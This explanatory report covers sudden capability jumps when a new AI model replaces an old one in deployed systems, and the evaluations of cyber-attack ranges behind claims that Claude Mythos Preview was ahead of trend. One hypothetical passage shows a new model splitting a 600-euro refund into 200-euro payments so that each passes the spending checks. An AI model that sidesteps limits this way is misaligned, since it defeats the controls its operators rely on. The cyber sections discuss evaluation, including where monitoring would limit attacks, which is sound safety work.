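# Sudden capability jumps when a new AI model replaces an old one in a working system, and how the effects spread

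## What happens when a model is replaced inside a working system

Model replacement means swapping one trained AI model for another inside software that people already rely on. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, but on its own it cannot look up an order, send a payment or remember last week's conversation. Companies therefore build software around it, connect that software to their records and tools, and keep people in charge of some decisions. Suppliers release new models several times a year, and a customer can often switch within a day. The effect may be slight, or the whole system may suddenly be able to do something it could not do the day before, so that the people and programs around it have to adjust.

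### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical company sells kitchen appliances online and uses an agent to handle customers' requests. An agent is a model in software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. The company rents its model from a supplier, so the company's software sends text to the supplier over the internet and gets text back.

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around the model. It writes the model's instructions, passes on the customer's message, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. The interviewees counted context, memory, tools, skills, permissions and orchestration (the coordination of the steps)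 as parts of the scaffold.

The new model also uses data stored before the change. The shop keeps order records and a returns policy, and the agent adds its own notes after each conversation, such as "this customer has had two faulty kettles". These notes remain after the model that wrote them is replaced. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that after a change of model, the software still starts, the database still returns results and no error appears, so there is no outward sign if the new model uses the old notes poorly.

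The agent also has tools to search orders, email customers, book a courier and pay refunds of up to 200 euros without asking anyone. Automatic checks block any reply that contains a card number and any refund larger than the price of the item. Two employees review the larger refunds. Arrangements like this are common. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls, meaning single requests by a model to use a tool. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls one at a time, so the figures are rough.

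Last, other systems act on what the agent produces. A warehouse program uses the agent's return orders to schedule collections, an accounts program records the agent's refunds, and a purchasing program counts complaints about each product and stops ordering the ones that break. The deployed system is the model together with everything listed here.

### A change of one line

A line in the shop's configuration names the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the move from the previous version as "mostly drop-in", and the basic edit is changing `claude-fable-5-1` to `claude-fable-5-2`. In September, Google (2026) gave similar instructions to customers with the simplest set-up of its Antigravity agent: "update the agent string and nothing else changes".

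Other systems are harder to update. Anthropic lists four changes that can break a customer's code. One is that an older tool for operating a computer now returns an error on nearly every platform. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* covers problems that may go unnoticed because they produce no error, and tells developers not to perform "a blind model-string replacement". For instance, if the shop had never set how long the model should reason before it answers, the new model could apply a different default, and the agent would become slower and more expensive although nobody had chosen that. The guide tells developers to search for prompts, tools, the code that reads the model's replies, routers, caches, price tables and tests, as well as the model's name.

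What the edit leaves unchanged matters more for sudden jumps than what it changes. The tools and permissions stay in place, and the warehouse and the accounts program still act on whatever they receive. A new employee usually gets access gradually, but a new model has all of it from the first request. The shop set its 200-euro limit after months of watching the old model, and nobody there has watched the new one.

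### The ability of the model and the ability of the system

A company cannot tell from a model's test score what its own agent will be able to do, because the model was tested with a particular scaffold, set of tools and time limit. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that comparing two such scores means comparing "two systems, not two models".

Researchers disagree about how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more on long tasks, among models of similar strength. In one of their examples, the software engineering test SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while six leading models in the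 standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another.

Comparisons like this mostly rest on a single run of each combination, and an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. To measure that variation, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on 45 hard software repairs and repeated many of the runs unchanged. At the median, an unchanged repeat switched the result between pass and fail on 13% of the tasks. Changing the scaffold also switched 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. The seven models differ widely in strength, a case that Zhang and colleagues exclude from their claim, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. But Liu and Han also measured twelve scaffold differences with the model held fixed on 445 mostly easier tasks, and eight were within five points, which makes it hard to support a general rule that the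 scaffold matters most.

Liu and Han's results also include two real replacements of a model by its successor from the same supplier. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the scaffold OpenCode, the number of repairs that passed rose from 19 of 45 to 27. With the same replacement in another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, the number went from 22 to 21 in one run and 20 in the next. The size of the gain in OpenCode is uncertain, because there were only 45 tasks and the older model was run only once in each scaffold. Even so, the pattern fits their main finding that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model inside it. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the number of passes barely changed, from 35 or 36 to 36 or 37.

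A better model can also make part of the scaffold unnecessary. According to Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5, earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools from a scaffold, but Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots.

A capability jump is a large rise in what a system can do within one model replacement. Whether it is also a discontinuity depends on how long the earlier rate of progress would have taken to reach the same level.

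Jumps can come from an overhang, which is a build-up of unused potential, such as tools and access already in place, that a better model can use at once. Suppose the shop connected the courier tool a year ago and never disconnected it, but the old model mixed up addresses so often that staff kept making the bookings by hand. The first model that gets addresses right can book couriers from its first day, without the shop building anything.

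The word is older, and other writers have applied it to other kinds of unused potential. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, used it for the thinking time that models could not yet put to good use. He also predicted that commercial value would arrive all at once, in a "sonic boom", because firms would still be fitting weaker models into their procedures when a model arrived that could simply replace a remote worker. His jump depends on firms having integrated little, whereas the shop's depends on integration already being complete.

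Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the independence models could handle and what they exercise in practice. Its data suggest that this gap does not always close on the day a new model is released. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The change is likely to be gradual where a person has to decide to hand over more work, which is not the case with the shop's courier tool.

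### Five ways a better model affects its surroundings

In a cascade, a change in one part of a system causes changes in other parts, which cause further changes. A better model can start a cascade in at least five ways.

A long task may become possible. Suppose that replacing a faulty oven takes the agent 20 steps, and that one wrong step spoils the order. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole order succeeds 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and the shop can stop doing oven replacements by hand. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. With a success rate *p* at each step, the longest task that a model completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 13 or 14 steps at 95% and 69 at 99%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states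 the relationship in terms of errors. The feasible length grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the error rate per step, so a model with a fifth of the errors can complete tasks about five times as long. The rule assumes that steps fail independently at a constant rate and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that the rate is not constant, since many models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, although recent models that reason before answering do not show this effect.

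A better model may also overload a later stage. The shop's two reviewers can check 250 refunds a day. The old model prepared 200 a day that needed their approval and the new one prepares 400, so the backlog grows by 150 a day. The reviewers are now the bottleneck, the stage that limits the whole system's output. Software teams have seen the same shift. Of the 20 builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 16 reported faster coding with agents and none reported slower coding, but the work moved to reviewing the agents' code.

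Some arrangements depend on an unwritten assumption about the old model. The 200-euro limit applies to each refund, and the old model never split a large refund into smaller ones. When a customer asks for 600 euros, the new model pays 200 three times, and every payment passes the checks. An outdated assumption can also limit a good model. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that fallbacks built for a weaker model had become "shackles" on a stronger one.

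Many systems may change on the same day because they share a supplier. The courier firm can easily absorb extra bookings from one shop, but not from forty shops whose agents all improved on Monday. Google offers a model name ending in "latest" and "hot-swaps" the model behind it at every new release, with two weeks' notice by email, though it advises most production applications to name a fixed version. Changing a default has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 became the default Opus model in Claude Code. Fixed versions only postpone the change, because suppliers retire old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. Every product built on a retiring model has to switch to another before the supplier withdraws the old one.

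Finally, the output may help build the next model. The shop might let its supplier train on the conversations that the agent resolved. Better conversations make better training data, so the next replacement is stronger or comes sooner. Such loops are common among people who build agents. Eighteen of the 20 whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed used coding agents in their daily work, and one who works on a commercial coding agent described using that same agent to improve it.

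The model does not have to malfunction in any of these five cases. An improvement can also start a cascade, and it may be harder to notice than a fault because operators mostly set alarms for errors, delays and complaints. Suppose the shop's new model records complaints more accurately than the old one did. The purchasing program counts more complaints against a certain mixer and stops ordering it, and the manufacturer loses a large customer and cuts a shift. No alarm sounds, because each part has worked as its designers intended. Editing the configuration line back would restore the old model in minutes, but it would not restore the manufacturer's lost orders.

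The same chain of effects could just as easily stop at the first step. A buyer who has to approve every cancelled order might see that only the record-keeping had changed, and keep the mixer. The real cases therefore have to show how large the jumps are when one model replaces another, and whether the surrounding systems absorb the change or amplify it. A simulated attack of 32 steps allows an unusually direct measurement of the size of the jumps.

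## A 32-step simulated attack: how a gradual gain becomes a sudden success

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried it on a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which no model had finished before. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Because the institute gives every model the same network and objective, the results come unusually close to measuring the effect of changing the model alone.

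### The test and its results

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. It divides an attack on a company into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

The scaffold is deliberately simple. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses data from the range and describes how such tests run. The model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. When its record grows too long, a summary replaces the older parts. The model receives feedback on whether it has completed the whole attack, but not on partial progress. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Everything the model reads counts towards the limit, including its own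 earlier record each time it rereads it.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the best of the earlier models and completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, a little over a third more, and the number of completed attacks rose from zero to three.

Because ten attempts is a small sample, a model that finishes 3 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The difference from earlier models is clearer than that range suggests, because six of those models made a total of 40 attempts with the full token limit and never finished.

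The AI Security Institute then tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in training. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the office part of that range's network. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much in about 37% of such comparisons. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger.

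The Decoder reported that Anthropic also gave this checkpoint to partner organisations. A partner's system could therefore have become more capable even though the model name in its configuration stayed the same.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and the institute later reported 3 of 10. So within weeks, customers of two suppliers had models that could complete an attack that no model could complete in March.

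### The arithmetic of a chain

As with the shop's oven replacements, if each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*. The *p* required for a given overall success rate is therefore the *n*th root of that rate. Finishing all 32 steps 30% of the time requires a *p* of about 0.963, and finishing them 60% of the time requires about 0.984.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Longest chain finished half the time |
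|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 19% | 14 steps |
| 0.963 | 30% | 18 steps |
| 0.984 | 60% | 43 steps |
| 0.99 | 72% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 97% | 693 steps |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.963 to 0.984, the number of finished attacks doubles, but someone who tested single steps would barely notice. In 100 trials they would see about four failures from the weaker model and two from the stronger one. In the last two rows, the success rates per step differ by less than one percentage point, but the chain lengths differ by a factor of ten. At 0.99, a test of single steps has little room left to show improvement, even though further gains at that point add the most to the length of the chain.

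### Why equal steps do not fit the results

The average number of steps completed provides a check on the formula, because the same *p* determines both. With *n* steps in a fixed order, the expected number completed before the first failure is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ, or *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*). An average of 16 out of 32 requires a *p* slightly above 0.953. A model with that success rate per step would finish the whole chain 22% of the time, so Opus 4.6 should have finished it in about two of its ten attempts, but it never did.

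Bad luck could explain that, since a model with a 22% success rate fails ten times in a row about 9% of the time. But Mythos Preview also finished less often than its average implies. An average of 22 steps corresponds to a *p* of about 0.976 and a completion rate of 46%, but the institute observed 30%.

A few hard steps would produce this pattern. Suppose that 30 of the 32 steps always succeed and only steps 16 and 25 are hard. A model that gets past each hard step 10% of the time completes 16 steps on average and finishes 1% of its attempts. If its replacement gets past each one 55% of the time, the average rises to 22 steps and the completion rate to 30%. The positions of the two hard steps are invented, and other arrangements would fit as well. However, this arrangement reproduces both models' results, while using a single value of *p* for each model does not.

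The failed attempts support the same conclusion. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete attempts, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps, hardly further than Opus 4.6 got. The new model's advantage came mostly from the attempts that got past the middle of the chain. McFadyen and colleagues add that the later checkpoint's average levelled off before the token limit, at a high value but still short of 32. If random slips were the only obstacle, more tokens should have kept raising the average.

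With 32 equal steps, occasional full successes would give warning well before regular ones appeared, and Opus 4.6 would have produced the first of them. If one or two barriers block the attack instead, the completion rate can stay near zero while the average rises slowly, and then increase steeply when a new model can do what its predecessors could not. To predict that increase, an observer would have to know which steps were blocking the attack, and the average does not show this.

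### What recovery from errors changes

An attacker who fails at a step can usually try again, but the formula treats every error as final. To allow for retries, *p* can be redefined as the chance of getting through a step within *k* tries, which is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ if the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is 70%, a model with one try per step would finish all 32 steps about once in 90,000 attempts. With two tries per step it would finish 5% of the time, with three 42%, and with four 77%.

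A model can therefore improve a great deal without making fewer mistakes, provided that it notices them and has enough tokens left to try again. In the April test, Mythos Preview's average was still rising at 100 million tokens, and the AI Security Institute expected further gains beyond that limit.

Retrying does not help when the failure has already spoiled the task or when the model does not know how to do it. Many models have also been bad at retrying. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of attack scenarios from the AI security testing company Irregular, describes a common pattern in which a model does well on individual tasks but fails to put them in sequence or repair the results of its own actions. A new model that closes this gap would look only slightly better in tests of individual tasks.

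### Experiments on long tasks

A network attack depends on planning, knowledge and careful execution. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that isolates execution. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

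On the same task, they found that a model's own earlier errors lead to more errors. They replaced some of the earlier answers in the record with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is a second way that replacing a model can produce a jump. If the new model's mistakes don't make its later answers less accurate, it gains most at the end of a long task, where the old model was least accurate.

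Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps are independent, these lengths correspond to one error in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. On that assumption, GPT-5's error rate per step is about 0.04 percentage points lower than Claude 4 Sonnet's, and it can do about five times as many additions. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary for long real-world work, but not sufficient.

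In a more recent study of harder and more varied tasks, McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on six sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. They split the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. A task was within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts, and reliability was the share of attempts at such tasks that succeeded. They measured efficiency by the number of tokens a solution took. Newer models improved in reach on all six sets, in reliability on five and in efficiency on four. In most sets, the gains in reach were mainly on the harder tasks.

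We would expect greater reach when a barrier falls, and greater reliability means a higher *p*. McFadyen and colleagues left The Last Ones out of this analysis because it is a single task, but both kinds of gain could have contributed to Mythos Preview's result. In their data, newer models also benefit more from large token limits. A company that tests a new model with a small token budget may therefore see little improvement until the model is in production.

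### The replacement threshold

A gradual gain can also have a sudden effect when what matters is how a system compares with whoever does the work now. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this argument in an essay quoted at length in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026). He writes that engines improved for 120 years without affecting the number of horses in the United States, and then 90% of the horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained a steady 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

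In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores, with a draw counting as half a point. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). A gain of 50 points a year adds up to 500 points in ten years. If the two sides were equal halfway through, the grandmaster began 250 points ahead and ended 250 behind, and the grandmaster's expected score fell from 81% to 19%. Jones's fall from 90% to 10% would take about 763 points, or 15 years at that pace, so his figures are too steep for his own rate of progress. His argument still holds, because with the corrected figures the grandmaster still goes from clear favourite to clear underdog within a decade.

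His claim that progress was steady holds up well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to beyond the best players, so they would have overtaken a club player long before a grandmaster. If the people who do a job vary in skill as much as chess players do, a model replaces them over years, but each of them experiences it as sudden.

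A business that compares a model with its own staff has a threshold of the same kind. Suppose employees at the kitchen-appliance shop get 2% of courier bookings wrong, and three successive models get 6%, 4% and 1.5% wrong. The shop keeps its staff on the bookings when the first two models come out, then hands all the bookings to the third, although the last improvement was only slightly larger than the one before. The change would be more gradual if the shop handed over the easy addresses first. It would be more sudden if the job were a long chain of steps, because the error rate for the whole job would then fall faster than the error rate per step.

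### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

Retrying is more effective in this test because failed tries carry no penalty. With unlimited retries and no alarms, the model from the earlier example, which succeeds on 70% of its tries, always finishes eventually. If every failed try carries a 5% risk that someone notices and shuts the attack down, it finishes all 32 steps 51% of the time. At a 20% risk, it finishes 7% of the time. Modest monitoring could therefore undo much of what a model gains from persistence, and a test without monitoring cannot measure how much.

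The institute has since built harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one that has stronger security controls and lacks the planted route that The Last Ones contained. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The success rate could not rise further between the two Astra models, so the improvement appeared in the median time and cost of a run, which fell from 42.6 hours and $429 to 15.4 hours and $168.

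Differences on individual tasks were much smaller. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that succeeds at each task 85% of the time would finish a chain of ten about 20% of the time, so gains of this size could explain much of a jump from failure to regular success. The test conditions may also explain some of the gap on Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

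Zero Energy is still easier to attack than a well-run company network in some ways, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ones. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. The network was also small and had no real users, so an attacker had less to search but also fewer ways in.

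Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, the skill that a closely watched network would test most directly, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

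## Was Claude Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

A model can be the first to do something without being ahead of the trend. If models had been improving steadily and the simulated attack was just beyond Claude Opus 4.6's abilities, an ordinary successor would have completed it too. To judge whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, researchers compare it with the rate at which earlier models improved.

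### Discontinuities in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group used this approach to look for sudden jumps in past technologies. The researchers divided the gain since the previous record by the earlier rate of progress, then subtracted the time that had passed. If a record rises from *y*₀ to *y*₁ in *t* years, and earlier progress was *r* a year, the discontinuity is (*y*₁ − *y*₀)/*r* − *t* years. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year when a new development took it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of earlier progress, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms.

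The group counted a discontinuity of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred as large. It called a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through a few scattered points.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines the 38 trends, out of about ninety suggested, that had enough data. It reports ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones. Nuclear weapons, for instance, increased explosive energy per unit of weight by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, according to AI Impacts (2015). Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so that share is at best an upper limit for technology in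 general.

Some of the jumps happened when gradual progress passed a threshold. After 1903, aircraft gradually became faster and flew farther, but none could hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, put the speed record for military loads 351 years ahead of its earlier trend. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest ships. The hard steps in the simulated attack are the same kind of threshold.

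Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A superconductor discovered in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a real jump at Mythos Preview would make faster progress afterwards more likely.

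### Time horizons and capability indices

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR first estimates how long a human expert would take on each task. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. In the usual form of this curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

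The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern resembles the hard barriers in the simulated attack more than a constant risk of random slips.

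The trend in time horizons also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 update that enlarged the task collection from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, puts the results of many tests on one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Models take different tests, and the tests differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI cannot simply average the scores. It uses a method from the statistics of school exams. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related mathematics index. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.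 Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results together. On the main index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The formula also shows why an easy test stops being informative as models improve. On a question with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2, a model whose ability rises from 150 to 155 goes from a 50% to a 73% chance of answering correctly. A rise from 175 to 180 increases the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%, a difference too small to detect with a test of ordinary length.

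### The measurements side by side

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses a separate index built from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic keeps its own version of the general index, which includes internal tests, and published the results in the system card (the testing report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4.7. The AI Security Institute measures time horizons on cyber tasks. It requires 80% success and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep the results comparable over time.

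| Measured by | Measure | Earlier trend | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | Straight line since early 2025 | About 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) | GPT-5.5: about 3 months ahead (1 to 5) |
| Anthropic | General index | 13.6 points a year | 5.8 points above the line, about 5 months | Opus 4.7: 1.0 point above, under 1 month |
| METR | 50% horizon, mainly software | Doubling every 89 days since 2024 | At least 16 hours | No result for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 |
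| AI Security Institute | 80% horizon, cyber | Doubling every 4.7 months | Above trend | GPT-5.5: above trend |

The months in Anthropic's row are the distance above the line divided by the line's slope (5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years). Similarly, if a model's horizon is *k* times as long as the trend predicts, the model is ahead by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ *k*. The AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and lowered it to 4.7 months in February 2026. A model with twice the predicted horizon would therefore be 8 months ahead of the older trend but 4.7 months ahead of the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but the institute could not tell by how much because it had too few long tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them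 every time.

METR ran into the same limit. When it published its result for Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks do not support reliable measurements above 16 hours. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others take.

METR also tested an early checkpoint. Epoch AI found that the early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that the later one was much stronger. Some people who argued over whether Mythos Preview had any lead were therefore talking about different versions of it.

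### Months of progress and years of adaptation

None of this is large enough to count as a discontinuity worth recording by AI Impacts' standard. On Epoch AI's index, ten years of progress at 13.6 points a year would be a jump of 136 points, but the best score rose by only 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On the AI Security Institute's newer trend, ten years is about 25 doublings, which would turn a horizon of one hour into more than 30 million hours. AI Impacts developed its thresholds for technologies whose records sometimes stood for decades, and in a field that moves this fast they exclude almost any conceivable jump.

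Whether people can cope depends on how long they need to respond. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace software that a sufficiently capable model could break into, and on trend such a model would arrive in 20 months. The hospital would have two months to spare, but if the model arrives seven months early, the hospital is exposed for five months.

Over longer periods, the steady trend causes more trouble than the jump. Ordinary progress adds 27 points on Anthropic's index in two years, compared with 5.8 points for the Mythos Preview jump. An institution that takes two years to change its rules would fall behind even if every model arrived on schedule. An early model leaves less time to prepare, which harms most the organisations that had planned to be ready just in time.

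### Possible explanations

The evidence for a real break comes from two companies' models and several independent tests. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is three months ahead of trend. GPT-5.5 was also above trend, which is hard to explain by anything specific to Anthropic. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a precedent. Epoch AI found a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast, in three of the four measures it examined. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

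Soon after a jump, it is hard to tell whether the rate of progress has changed too. In Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the estimated speedup depends on when the faster period began. Progress on the company's index sped up by a factor of 1.86 if that period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute wrote that it could not yet distinguish an isolated break from a new trend.

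Mythos Preview may instead have been a larger model that followed the usual trend. Leaked material reportedly placed it in a new tier above Opus. Moving to a larger size gives a company a one-time gain, after which its models improve at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was close to the old trend, which fits this account. That result would also fit a real break limited to the largest models, so it is stronger evidence against a general speed-up than against the jump itself. Part of the lead could also be due to timing, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. If Anthropic had waited two months for an ordinary release, the measured lead would have been two months shorter.

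The lead could also be larger than it looks, because the tests were too easy. Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score on two of the tests in Epoch AI's cyber index, and its advantage over GPT-5.5 became clear only when harder tests appeared. The highest possible score on even these harder tests is uncertain. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws, but its developers estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the required attack. Epoch AI treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score, and reached similar conclusions with any maximum from 50% upwards.

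A shortage of hard tasks can also exaggerate a lead, because a few lucky results then move the estimate a long way. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so a successor could appear to double the horizon without being much better.

Finally, Anthropic selected the tests in its own index, and a company may train its models hardest for the tests it tracks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found a less impressive jump. His conversion seems to contain errors, because its score for Claude 3 Opus does not match the public one. But the choice of tests can change a comparison. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but lost by 164 to 167 on software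 engineering tests alone.

Selection bias explains the level of Anthropic's scores better than it explains the jump. A constant bias would have raised earlier models' scores too, so to produce the jump, the bias would have had to grow suddenly with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also found a lead in its cyber index, which Anthropic has less influence over, although one of the four tests that contributed most to that result was Anthropic's own.

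The best-supported claim is that Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the trend at building attacks from known flaws. Epoch AI does not extend this claim to finding flaws, because it had no public test of that skill hard enough to measure further improvement, and because the companies that used Mythos Preview to find flaws also began spending far more on the search.

### Continuous progress or breaks

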